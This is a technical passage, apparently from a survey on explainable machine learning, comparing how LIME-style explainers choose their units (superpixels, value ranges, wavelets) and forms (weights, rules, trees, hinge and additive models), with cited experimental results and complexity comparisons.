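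Both choices are defensible because they answer different questions. Painting a patch black tests what the classifier does without any information from the patch, assuming that black itself means nothing to it, while inpainting tests whether the patch matters more than whatever would normally be there. The choice of replacement also matters in tables, where replacing 22 with 27 can have a very different effect from replacing it with 70. LIME also samples each feature independently, even if the features are strongly correlated in the real data, so it may query the black box on a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

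### How many regions, and where their edges fall

If an explanation consists of exactly five regions of a picture, there are 252 possible explanations when the picture is divided into 10 regions and 75,287,520 when it is divided into 100. With 100 regions, an explanation can isolate a small object that a coarser division would merge with its surroundings. But the finer division also excludes some explanations that the coarser one allows. Five regions cover about half of the picture when there are 10 and only about a twentieth when there are 100, so "the whole dog" may no longer fit within the limit. Small regions are also harder to interpret, since a patch of fur could come from almost any part of the animal.

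The number of queries also constrains how many regions an explanation can use. Ten regions can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and an explainer that makes 5,000 queries can cover nearly all of them. A hundred regions have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the surrogate has to estimate ten times as many weights from the same 5,000 queries.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the division matters. They trained a standard image network on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of letters, invoices and other documents in 16 classes. They used LIME to explain the network's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They varied the method of dividing the page and the number of queries, from 100 to 8,000. In every test, they blacked out hidden regions and used a linear surrogate with no limit on the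 number of weights.

Two of the methods, Quickshift and SLIC, produce ordinary superpixels. The others use the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a regular grid, or the boxes plus a grid over the rest of the page. Consistency in the table is the rank correlation between the weights from repeated runs. R² measures how well the surrogate reproduces the black box's scores, where 1 is perfect. For insertion, the researchers started with every region hidden and restored the most important ones first, so a high average score is good. For deletion, they hid the most important regions first, so a low score is good.

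| Division of the page | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
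| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did better than both kinds of superpixel on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this partly to how well the boxes match a document's structure, but the most consistent explanations came from the plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text. Adding a 30 × 10 grid to the text boxes made the explanations less consistent than SLIC's. Consistency therefore seems to depend more on the number of regions than on their meaning. They also found that pages with more regions needed more queries to reach a given consistency.

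The insertion scores for the text boxes may be too high. The space between the boxes belongs to no region, so it presumably stays visible when everything else is hidden, leaving the page layout available to the network. When that space became a separate region, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179.

A test on 60 documents is more convincing. Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that reveals their class, and earlier researchers had found that networks rely on these codes for between 25% and 50% of their predictions. The text-box explanations ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of the 60 documents. SLIC's explanations placed it among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so someone who saw only the top five regions would not have known that the network was using the code.

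SLIC had plenty of regions, since in one document the code ranked 71st. The trouble was where their edges fell, because a superpixel could take in both the code and the blank paper around it. (The researchers chose the 15 documents because the text boxes had found the code, so the test can't show how often SLIC finds a code that the boxes miss.)

An earlier experiment also found that the choice of superpixels matters, but measured success differently. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells. They marked the sign of infection in each image by hand and measured its overlap with the region LIME ranked first, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Across 85 correctly classified cells, the overlap averaged 0.52 for LIME's default superpixel method,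 Quickshift, compared with 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed.

Much of that gap came from tuning. Schallner and colleagues adjusted the other methods to maximise the overlap, and when they did the same for Quickshift, it reached 0.89. The overlap also measures how well an explanation agrees with a person rather than with the network. On the scanned documents, a person asked to mark what makes a page an invoice would probably not mark the identification code, so an explanation that correctly showed the network relying on it would score badly.

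### Value ranges in tables

By default, LIME cuts each numerical feature into four ranges that contain equal shares of the data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what this does to the explanation. They assumed a large number of samples and no limit on the number of features. If the black box is itself linear and gives a feature the weight λ, LIME's weight for that feature is

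λ × (average value in the case's own range − mean of the other ranges' averages)

Suppose a black box deducts one point from an applicant's score for every 1,000 requested, and requests are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000. The four ranges then have averages of 2,500, 7,500, 12,500 and 17,500. An applicant who wants 11,000 is in the third range. The other three averages have a mean of about 9,170, which is 3,330 less than 12,500, so LIME gives the amount a weight of −3.33. An applicant who wants 9,000 is in the second range, and the same calculation gives +3.33. LIME therefore shows the amount counting against the first applicant and in favour of the second, although the black box deducts a point per 1,000 from both.

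With five ranges instead of four, both applicants are in the middle one, from 8,000 to 12,000. The average amount in that range is 10,000, the same as the average across the other four. LIME's weight for the amount is therefore zero, however large the deduction per 1,000. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in an experiment with ten features, where all ten weights fell close to zero when the number of ranges went from four to five.

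In a sense these answers are correct. Sokol and colleagues explain that LIME's weight indicates whether being inside a range raises or lowers the score compared with being outside it. For a request in the middle of the scale, the effects of smaller and larger requests cancel out. But an applicant who reads that the amount had no effect is very unlikely to understand it as a comparison between ranges.

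The analysis also shows that, for a linear black box, each LIME weight is proportional to the true one, and that any feature a black box ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. However, everyone whose features fall in the same ranges gets the same explanation, again apart from noise. Applicants who want 10,100 and 14,900 would see identical weights for the amount, while one who wants 9,900 would see a weight with the opposite sign.

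The width of the neighbourhood can have similar effects. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied a black box that computes 10 times one feature minus 10 times another. LIME gave the features weights of 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, and reducing the width to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. That version of LIME measured distances between the actual inputs. The standard version measures them between the rows of ones and zeros, and the later paper proves that the width then does not affect the weights for a linear black box. With a nonlinear model of wine data, though, changing the width could still reverse a weight's sign.

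Sokol and Flach suggest choosing the ranges with the black box's outputs in mind, for example by growing a decision tree and using its splits. On four datasets, they compared how uniform the outcomes were within the regions made by trees and by quarter ranges. On Boston house prices, a tree needed 80 regions to do better than the quarter ranges' 441. On a diabetes dataset, it needed 224 to do better than 428. The trees had an advantage, because a tree is grown to make its regions uniform and the researchers scored it on the same data they used to grow it. They also used the true outcomes instead of a black box's predictions.

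Quarter ranges, average colours and Quickshift all date from the first version of LIME. In the journal version of *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) complain that researchers commonly reuse such representations "without much afterthought" and that the earliest ones still dominate.

### Units that experts can use

Readers don't always want an explanation in terms of the input's parts. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, draw on five projects in which they built models or explanations for experts with no training in machine learning. In one, social workers used a risk score from a linear model with over 400 features to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Although people had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary language, most of the social workers' confusion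 and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

Some of the features were badly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and better wording would presumably help. Others seemed unrelated to the risk, such as whether the family received food aid. Leaving food aid out of the units would make the explanations look more sensible. But if the model uses food aid, it would also make them less faithful, and the social workers would lose a good reason to question the score.

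The projects differed in how much detail people wanted. For online courses, the most useful features were abstract ones such as "participation", which combines students' completed work with their use of the course materials. Security analysts found raw log entries more useful than features computed from them, because they had to look up the specific internet domains a suspect machine had contacted. Doctors predicting complications after heart surgery also found some summary features harder to interpret than the original measurements. These lessons come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, but they suggest that no single level of detail suits everyone.

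"Participation", for example, is a concept people have named, but the model may not contain it as such. To switch it off, an explainer would have to turn "low participation" into specific numbers of problem sets, hours of video and discussion posts. Many combinations would fit, just as many ages fit "over 25", and the black box might treat them differently. Users also need to understand fully what went into the concept, as Zytek and colleagues stress.

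### Wavelets

Some units have no everyday name but still make short, faithful explanations possible. Kolek and his co-authors illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a point on a plane and whose answer depends mainly on the point's direction from the centre. If an explanation can mention only one unit, neither the horizontal nor the vertical position comes close to determining the answer for a given point, but when the same point is described by direction and distance, direction is enough.

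CartoonX, a method for images, uses wavelets. A wavelet is a small ripple with a particular position, size and orientation, and any picture is a sum of wavelets of different strengths. A smooth area such as a clear sky needs only a few large wavelets, while a sharp edge needs many small ones. CartoonX learns a mask over the wavelets much as Fong and Vedaldi learned one over pixels. It penalises every wavelet it keeps and replaces the rest with noise.

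The explanation is a simplified picture made from the wavelets that remain. Sharp detail takes many wavelets to represent, so any that survives was probably important to the classifier. One network labelled a photo of a man holding a dog as "diaper". In the simplified picture the man appears to be holding a baby, which suggests that the network associated his pose with babies. This interpretation depends on what the viewer sees in the picture, and the researchers also show examples they couldn't interpret.

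On 100 random ImageNet photos, CartoonX preserved the network's output with a smaller share of its units than the pixel-based methods needed. Wavelets chosen at random did no better than random pixels, so switching to wavelets doesn't by itself explain the advantage. But CartoonX took 45 seconds to explain one image, compared with half a second for Integrated Gradients.

A year later, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) criticised their own CartoonX in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. CartoonX penalises blurred areas so lightly that they can remain in the picture even when they don't matter to the classifier, and viewers had trouble interpreting them. It also had no clear advantage over smooth pixel masks. Their new method, ShearletX, adds a penalty for everything that remains visible, which removes the irrelevant blur. It also replaces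 wavelets with shearlets, which are stretched and tilted to follow edges and can therefore draw them with fewer pieces.

For an idealised image with unlimited resolution, masking shearlets provably can't create an edge that wasn't in the original. Unrestricted pixel masks can, which is why Fong and Vedaldi had to force their masks to be smooth. Using shearlets as the units largely prevents these artificial edges without that constraint.

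### Can an on/off surrogate approximate the model?

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats LIME and seven other explainers as methods of approximating the black box around an input. This invites an objection to on/off units, because one function can approximate another only if both accept the same inputs. The lender's black box accepts any amount of money, but the surrogate accepts only a one or a zero, so strictly speaking the surrogate cannot approximate it.

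One reply is to treat the recoding as part of the surrogate. The combined function takes an amount, finds which range it falls in, and returns a score, so it can be compared directly with the black box. It is a crude approximation because its output is constant within each range and jumps at the edges. Narrower ranges would reduce the error within each range.

This reply is more limited for images, because the recoding applies only to pictures made by switching off parts of one photo. The surrogate therefore approximates the black box only on those pictures. With ten regions, there are 1,024 such pictures, and none shows the same dog from a different angle. The objection is weakest for text, because a word is either in a review or not, whichever model processes it.

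The objection is strongest when a user reads the surrogate's weights as rates of change. A linear surrogate that approximates a linear black box should recover the black box's weights, but LIME's are only proportional to them. In the loan example, the multiplier was positive for one applicant, negative for another, and zero for both once there were five ranges.

Sokol and colleagues note that the recoding is optional for tables. If the surrogate used the amount itself, both applicants would see a deduction of one point per 1,000, which is exactly what the black box applies. This works well when the black box's score changes steadily with the amount. If the lender instead rejects every request above 5,000 and accepts the rest, "more than 5,000" describes the rule better than any rate per 1,000.

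## Choosing the form of the explanation: weights, rules, trees and formulas

After choosing the units of an explanation, a designer must choose a form that combines them, such as a list of weights, a rule, a tree or a formula. Each form can state some relationships briefly and others only at length or not at all. A small invented example shows how most of these forms differ.

A bank's black box flags a card payment when either the card or the customer's phone is abroad, but not both. (If both are abroad, the customer is probably travelling.) Let x₁ be 1 if the card is abroad and 0 if it is at home, and define x₂ the same way for the phone. The black box then computes the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂.

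| Card abroad (x₁) | Phone abroad (x₂) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the four cases are equally common. The bank flags half of the payments with the card abroad and half of those with the card at home, so the card's location gives no information by itself, and neither does the phone's. The least-squares linear fit therefore gives both features a weight of zero and outputs 1/2 for every payment, explaining none of the variation. A tree that splits on the card's location and then on the phone's reproduces the bank's flags exactly. So does the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂, in which the last term cancels the other two when both are abroad.

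### Weights

A sparse linear explanation usually looks like a bar chart, with one bar per feature pointing towards or away from the decision. The explanation's size is the number of non-zero weights. Each weight stays the same whatever values the other features have, so the chart can't show that a feature matters only in combination with another.

Fitting the surrogate around one case helps a little. Suppose the card and the phone are both abroad, and each feature in the neighbourhood keeps its value with probability 0.73, as in the experiments on anchored surrogates. The best linear fit is about 1.07 − 0.46x₁ − 0.46x₂, which explains 35% of the variation. The weights correctly show that moving either the card or the phone back home makes a flag more likely. But the surrogate gives its highest output, 1.07, when both are at home, and the bank doesn't flag that payment.

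The same problem occurs with real models. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) return to the Eskimo dog photo they used to compare ways of hiding patches. LIME gave two neighbouring patches weights of 0.41 and 0.33. With only the first patch visible, the network's probability for "Eskimo dog" was 77%, and revealing the second raised it to 81%. The second patch therefore added 4 percentage points, although its weight suggests 33. Some of this gap is due to the average-colour fill, which left the hidden patches recognisable. But two adjacent patches of the same dog probably also give the network much of the same information, and a sum of separate weights cannot represent that overlap.

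### Single rules and sufficient features

A rule such as "if the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and wants more than 5,000, then the loan is denied" states a combination of conditions, and its size is the number of conditions. Readers can check whether it applies to them. It doesn't rank the conditions by importance or explain decisions about people it doesn't cover. For the bank, the rule "if the card is abroad and the phone is at home, then the payment is flagged" is correct but covers only a quarter of payments.

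Anchors accepts a rule that holds for most of the inputs it covers. A stricter approach requires a proof that the rule holds for all of them. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their present values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. The full list of features is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a sufficient set minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. In the paper's example, fixing features 2 and 3 together guarantees the decision and fixing either alone does not, so the pair is minimal, but it isn't minimum because feature 1 is sufficient by itself. For the bank, the only sufficient set is the card and the phone together.

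The reader sees a list of features or a picture with marked pixels, neither of which shows which way a feature pushed the decision or what would reverse it. The set also depends on how far the features are allowed to vary. If no change within that range can alter the decision, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation is blank.

Most methods for neural networks look for a minimal set, because finding a minimum set can take exponentially many proofs, each an NP-hard problem. The usual procedure goes through the features in some order and lets each one vary if a solver can prove that the decision would not change. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the result can depend heavily on this order.

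FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) frees many pixels at once. It calculates a linear upper bound on each rival class's score relative to that of the predicted class, and from this a worst-case contribution for each pixel. It then frees the pixels with the smallest contributions, keeping their total too small to change the prediction. Testing pixels one at a time wouldn't justify freeing them together, because pixels that are harmless individually can jointly change the prediction. Freeing a batch makes tighter bounds possible, so FAME repeats the process until it can free no more pixels. An exact method, VERIX+, can then remove any unnecessary pixels that remain.

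Boumazouza and colleagues compared this combination with VERIX+ alone on four networks, two for handwritten digits and two for traffic signs. The table gives average results per image.

| Network | Features, VERIX+ | Seconds, VERIX+ | Features, FAME and VERIX+ | Seconds, FAME and VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 224 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 114 | 33.8 |
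| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 138.1 |

The combination was faster on every network, though only slightly on the first, and returned smaller sets on three of the four. These sets are minimal but not short, since 224 pixels is more than a quarter of a 784-pixel digit image. The guarantee is also narrow, because the digit experiments let each free pixel's brightness change by at most 0.05. Allowing larger changes could not shrink the smallest sufficient set and might enlarge it. A person might still see 224 marked pixels as a shape, but nobody would read a rule with 224 conditions, so the same number of features can be readable in an image and unreadable in a table.

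FAME also needs the network's weights to calculate its bounds. An outsider who can only query a lender's model can't use it.

### Rule sets

A set of rules can describe behaviour that a single rule can't. For example, describing the bank's behaviour takes two rules for "flagged" and a default of "not flagged". The size of a rule set can be measured in several ways, including the number of rules, the total number of conditions and the length of the longest rule.

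If the rules are unordered, a case may match more than one or none, so the explanation needs a tie-break and a default. An ordered list joined by "else if" avoids this. But Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, object that a reader of such a list has to consider all the rules above a given rule to understand it.

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which describes the whole model with unordered rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the rules inside it describe how the model treats that group. A doctor can name features of interest, such as smoking and exercise, and MUSE then builds the outer conditions from those features only.

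MUSE searches among conditions that hold for at least 1% of the data. Its score rewards agreement with the black box and the number of cases covered. It penalises conditions, overlapping rules and the use of the same feature on both levels. MUSE also sets fixed limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, 5 groups and 7 conditions in any outer or inner part of a rule.

The search is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible score, but the experiments are better evidence for the method. The score subtracts each penalty from a large constant, and an empty rule set has no penalties, so it would also meet the guarantee if the terms were weighted equally.

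In the main experiment, the black box was a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE matched the network's answer for about 80% of people, while the other rule-based methods needed at least twenty conditions to do as well. When the researchers counted rules instead of conditions, MUSE was no better than IDS, which produces ordinary rule sets and was developed earlier by two of the same researchers.

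They then gave 33 people an explanation from one of three methods and asked them five questions about it. Those with MUSE's rules answered 94.5% correctly and took 160 seconds per question. Those with IDS answered 89.2% correctly in 231 seconds, and those with an ordered list answered 83.7% correctly in 369 seconds. Another 11 people saw a MUSE explanation built around the features in each question and answered 98.3% correctly in 78 seconds.

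With roughly 11 people per method, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, though the differences in time are large. People could find the answers to the questions in the rules themselves, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy. The study therefore measured how well people read the explanation rather than how well they could predict the network.

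### Trees

In a tree, every case follows exactly one path, so there are no overlaps or gaps. A tree's size is usually measured by its depth and its number of leaves, the endpoints of those paths. Because the output is constant within each leaf, trees are awkward for describing gradual change. If a lender deducts a point for every 1,000 requested, a tree has to approximate that straight line with a series of steps.

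LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), the method behind the loan example, fits a tree and shows the reader only a few of its paths. To build the tree, Guidotti and colleagues first generate about 1,000 neighbours of the applicant with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with identical copies of the applicant, then swaps and randomly changes their values over ten generations, each time favouring versions that stay close to the original and get the desired decision from the black box. One run generates neighbours with the same decision as the applicant and another generates neighbours with the opposite decision, so the tree has plenty of examples on both sides of the boundary.

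The applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule. For the counterfactuals, LORE examines every path to the opposite decision and counts the conditions the applicant fails to meet. In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan, and the tree has four paths to approval. Two of them require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job. The other two require two changes each, so LORE discards them.

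This count treats changing jobs and earning a little more as equally difficult, and it can lead to recommendations that are impossible to follow. For a defendant whom COMPAS rates as high risk, the paper gives the rule "39 or under, African-American, reoffender", and one of the counterfactuals changes his race to Native American. The defendant can't use this as advice, but an auditor would want to know that the surrogate depends on race.

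Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on three datasets and three kinds of black box. They tried LIME with two to ten features and used its best result. LORE's tree matched the black box's prediction for the person being explained more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations, for example 94% of the time against 83% for a random forest (a collection of many trees) on the COMPAS data. LIME matched it more often in the other three, with the largest lead for a neural network on income data, at 99.8% against 91.8%. On the German credit data, LORE's rules averaged only about two conditions.

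The counterfactuals were much less reliable than the rules. When LORE used one to create a specific altered version of a person, the black box gave the predicted new answer only 59% of the time. The rate was between 35% and 50% with other ways of generating neighbours, so the genetic algorithm helped. But about two in five people who followed the advice exactly would still get the old decision. LORE's designers ran no tests with readers.

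LIMEtree explains image predictions by fitting one tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME has to fit a separate linear surrogate for each class, and the reader has to work out how they relate. Sokol and Flach can extract from the tree whichever explanation a person asks for, such as the smallest set of patches that still gives "tennis ball", or what would have to change to get "golden retriever" with the ball still in the picture.

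LIMEtree measures a tree's size as its depth divided by the number of patches, or as its number of leaves divided by the number of possible on/off combinations of patches. With ten patches, a tree with 1,024 leaves can store the black box's output for every combination, so its fidelity on those pictures is perfect. A smaller tree can match the black box exactly on one picture per leaf. LIMEtree does this by setting each leaf's prediction to the black box's output for the picture in that leaf with the fewest hidden patches. The prediction may then be less accurate for the other pictures in the leaf.

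On 100 ImageNet photos, the error for the top three classes was 0.0255 with LIME, 0.0012 with a tree and 0.0029 with a tree whose leaves had been corrected in this way. The average tree depth was 56% of the number of patches. For ten patches, that means five or six questions and up to 64 leaves, while LIME needs only ten weights and a constant for each class. But without the correction, a depth of a third of the number of patches was always enough to match LIME, which for ten patches means about eight leaves.

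Sokol and Flach argue that a deep tree does not hurt readability if the reader sees only a counterfactual taken from it. Even a long rule can be easy to show for an image, as a single picture with some patches hidden, but a long rule about a loan applicant cannot be shown this way.

In a pilot study, eight people, six with a background in machine learning, used LIME and LIMEtree to judge how one object in a picture affected the network's confidence about another. They got 25% more answers right with LIMEtree, but all of them rated its tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME's charts easy or very easy. The study had no interactive version, so participants had to extract the answers from the tree by hand.

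### Hinges and soft splits

Piecewise linear models combine slopes with thresholds. Suppose the lender ignores the amount up to 5,000 and then deducts a point for every further 1,000. A single "hinge" term describes this:

−max(0, amount − 5,000) / 1,000

The reader could picture a hinge term as a line that is flat and then bends, for example downwards. The formula's size depends on how many hinge terms it has and how many features one term may multiply. If the designer forbids multiplying features, the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and can't express exclusive-or.

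*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) fits such hinge-based models around individual cases and tests them on five datasets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths. Their average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's, but the method also samples differently, drawing inputs directly from the neighbourhood instead of giving distant ones a low weight. LEMON is a fairer comparison because it samples the same way but fits a linear surrogate. Its error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the hinge-based models' error was 32% lower than LEMON's.

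The gain varied considerably. For a random forest on wine data, the error fell from 0.120 to 0.051 at a width of 1, while for a neural network on credit data it fell only from 0.250 to 0.234. On breast cancer data with LIME's default width, the hinges did worse than LEMON for the neural network, with an error of 0.287 against 0.228. The paper doesn't report how many terms the surrogates used, so it is unclear how much complexity the improvement required.

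The reader doesn't see the hinges either, because Shrestha and colleagues calculate each feature's contribution by adding up the coefficients of the terms that involve it. An applicant who asks for 3,000 would see the same contribution as one who asks for 8,000, although the amount has no effect on the first. The explanation also leaves out the bend at 5,000, which a linear surrogate could not have expressed.

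*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead replaces a tree's yes-or-no splits with gradual transitions. The method fits an ordinary tree around the case and converts it to an equivalent small neural network. It then softens the splits and trains the network to match the black box more closely. The table shows R², where 1 is a perfect match, for five of the paper's eight datasets. The black box is always a neural network.

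| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every dataset except Ames Housing, where the plain linear surrogate was clearly better. The linear surrogate also beat the ordinary tree on Diabetes. The black boxes for these two datasets probably behave almost linearly near the explained cases, and an ordinary tree's step function approximates linear behavior poorly. On California Housing, most of the gain over the linear surrogate came from switching to an ordinary tree.

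The neural trees' explanations varied more between repeated runs than the linear ones on every dataset, though usually only slightly. The neural tree was the best of the three at giving similar explanations to similar cases on only four datasets, even though smooth splits should help with this.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that a reader can still follow a path from top to bottom of a tree with soft splits. But every leaf in such a tree contributes to the output, whereas in an ordinary tree the path alone determines it. At the softness used in the experiments, a feature that lies 0.5 above its threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 produces a signal of 0.46, where a hard split would give 1. The path therefore only roughly summarizes the surrogate, and some of the measured fidelity comes from parts that the reader doesn't see.

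### Additive models with interactions

An additive model is a sum of terms that each depend on a few features. A lender's score might be the sum of a constant, a curve for age, a curve for loan amount, and a term for age and loan amount together. A reader can view each one-feature term as a graph and each two-feature term as a coloured grid. The model's size is the number of terms, and its "order" is the largest number of features in one term.

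With single-feature terms only, the best fit to exclusive-or again predicts 1/2 for every payment. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact. But if the bank also checked the location of the customer's laptop, and flagged a payment whenever an odd number of the three were abroad, the best model with single-feature and pair terms would again predict 1/2 for every payment. A term for all three would make the fit exact, but it has no simple graph.

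Refaeli and colleagues study how interactions affect the search for sufficient features. Their neural networks are additive by design, so the guarantees apply to the model that makes the decisions. A proof about an additive surrogate fitted to a black box wouldn't necessarily hold for the black box itself.

Without interactions, the smallest sufficient set is fairly easy to find. Each feature has its own worst-case effect on the score, so one can fix the features with the largest effects first and stop when the rest can't change the decision. The number of proofs grows in proportion to the model's size. Refaeli and colleagues prove that interactions among a fixed, small number of features can make the problem as hard in the worst case as it is for neural networks in general.

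They offer two ways around this. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets each term choose its own values for the free features. In their example, features 1 and 3 are fixed, feature 2 is free, and two terms depend on it. If feature 2 is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. The stricter test allows feature 2 to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other, for a total of −4, and rejects the set. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but may be larger than necessary. The advantage is that the computer can find the worst case for each term separately.

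The other is to keep the interactions sparse, so that the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups. The ordinary definition then works, and the method finds a true minimum. On all nine datasets, its sets were smaller on average than those from two methods that remove features one at a time. On German credit data, it needed 31% of the features, while the other two needed 66% and 55%, so a minimal set can be twice the size of a minimum one. Under the stricter definition, its sets were smaller than those from both other methods on only four of the nine datasets.

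### Can the forms be ranked?

Expressive power alone is a poor way to rank these forms because it ignores how large an explanation must be. A small tree can express exclusive-or, which a linear model can't. But to add up ten yes-or-no features, a linear model needs ten weights, while an exact tree needs 1,024 leaves, because changing any feature changes the total.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a different criterion, under which one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering questions about its decisions takes less computation. They considered three questions about models with yes-or-no features. "Easy" in the table means that the time needed to answer a question grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

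| Question | Linear model | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set of features? | Easy | NP-hard | Harder still |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | As hard as any counting problem of this kind | Easy | As hard as any counting problem of this kind |

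Neural networks never do better than linear models or trees, which agrees with common opinion. Neither linear models nor trees are better at every task. For a linear model, the smallest sufficient set of features can be found by sorting the features by how much each could hurt the decision. This doesn't work for a tree, because a feature may matter on some paths and not on others. Counting the inputs that get a "yes" is easier with a tree, since it only requires adding up the inputs in each "yes" leaf. For a linear model, it requires counting how many combinations of weights exceed a threshold.

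The ranking measures a computer's effort, which can differ from a reader's. Lakkaraju and Caruana say that a tree with a hundred levels isn't interpretable, and they want few non-zero weights in a linear model for the same reason. A computer can sort 10,000 weights almost instantly, but a person can't use the resulting list. The ranking also describes how computation grows with the size of a model, whereas a designer usually chooses among small surrogates. With five yes-or-no features, there are only 32 possible inputs, so a computer can answer all three questions for any form by checking every input.

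The criterion matters more when the surrogate is large and the reader sees only an answer extracted from it. LORE's counterfactuals are an answer to the first question in the table, apart from details of how LORE counts changes. Finding them takes little computation because the surrogate is a tree.

For explanations that people read in full, layout matters as well. Lakkaraju and Caruana note that two-level rule sets can express exactly what ordinary rule sets, lists and trees can. Yet in the later study, people answered questions more than twice as fast with the two-level rules as with an ordered list. In LIMEtree's pilot study, participants found the weights easier to use but got more answers right with the tree, which makes the forms even harder to rank.

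## How rich the set must be to match the model

After choosing units and a form, a designer still doesn't know whether any explanation of that kind can match the black box. For instance, a linear surrogate can't reproduce a sudden threshold, however carefully the designer fits it. Making the set of surrogates richer sometimes solves this problem and sometimes doesn't help at all.

### Eight explainers, one problem

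In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show that LIME and seven other popular explainers all solve the same problem, which they call local function approximation. Each one fits a linear surrogate g to the black box f around an input x:

g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random changes ξ

Here ξ (xi) is a random change to x, and the neighbourhood is the distribution of these changes. The loss ℓ must average to zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. Some explainers compare the outputs of f and g, while others compare their gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature.

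The last column of the table shows what each explainer outputs when the black box is linear. "Rate" is the black box's weight for a feature, and "value" is the feature's value in the explained case.

| Explainer | Changes to the input | What g must match | Result for a linear black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched off, small changes weighted most | Outputs | Rate × value |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, weights from game theory | Outputs | Rate × value |
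| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Change in output | Rate × value |
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Outputs | Rate |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradients | Rate |
| Vanilla Gradients | Noise shrinking to zero | Gradients | Rate |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | Rate × value |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input multiplied by a number approaching 1 | Gradients | Rate × value |

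SmoothGrad shows how the equivalence works. It adds noise to the input many times, computes the black box's gradient each time, and averages the results. A linear surrogate has the same gradient everywhere, equal to its weights. The mean of the sampled gradients has the smallest average squared distance from them, so using it as the weights gives the linear surrogate that best fits those gradients.

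This explains why two explainers can disagree about a decision even if neither has malfunctioned. They have fitted g to different inputs or compared different quantities. (Some well-known methods, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, don't fit the framework.)

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Since each explainer fits one neighbourhood, it is natural to ask how badly its surrogate can do in another. The answer depends on how far the black box is from the whole candidate class. Han and colleagues define this distance as

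d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over all inputs x of ℓ(f, g, x)

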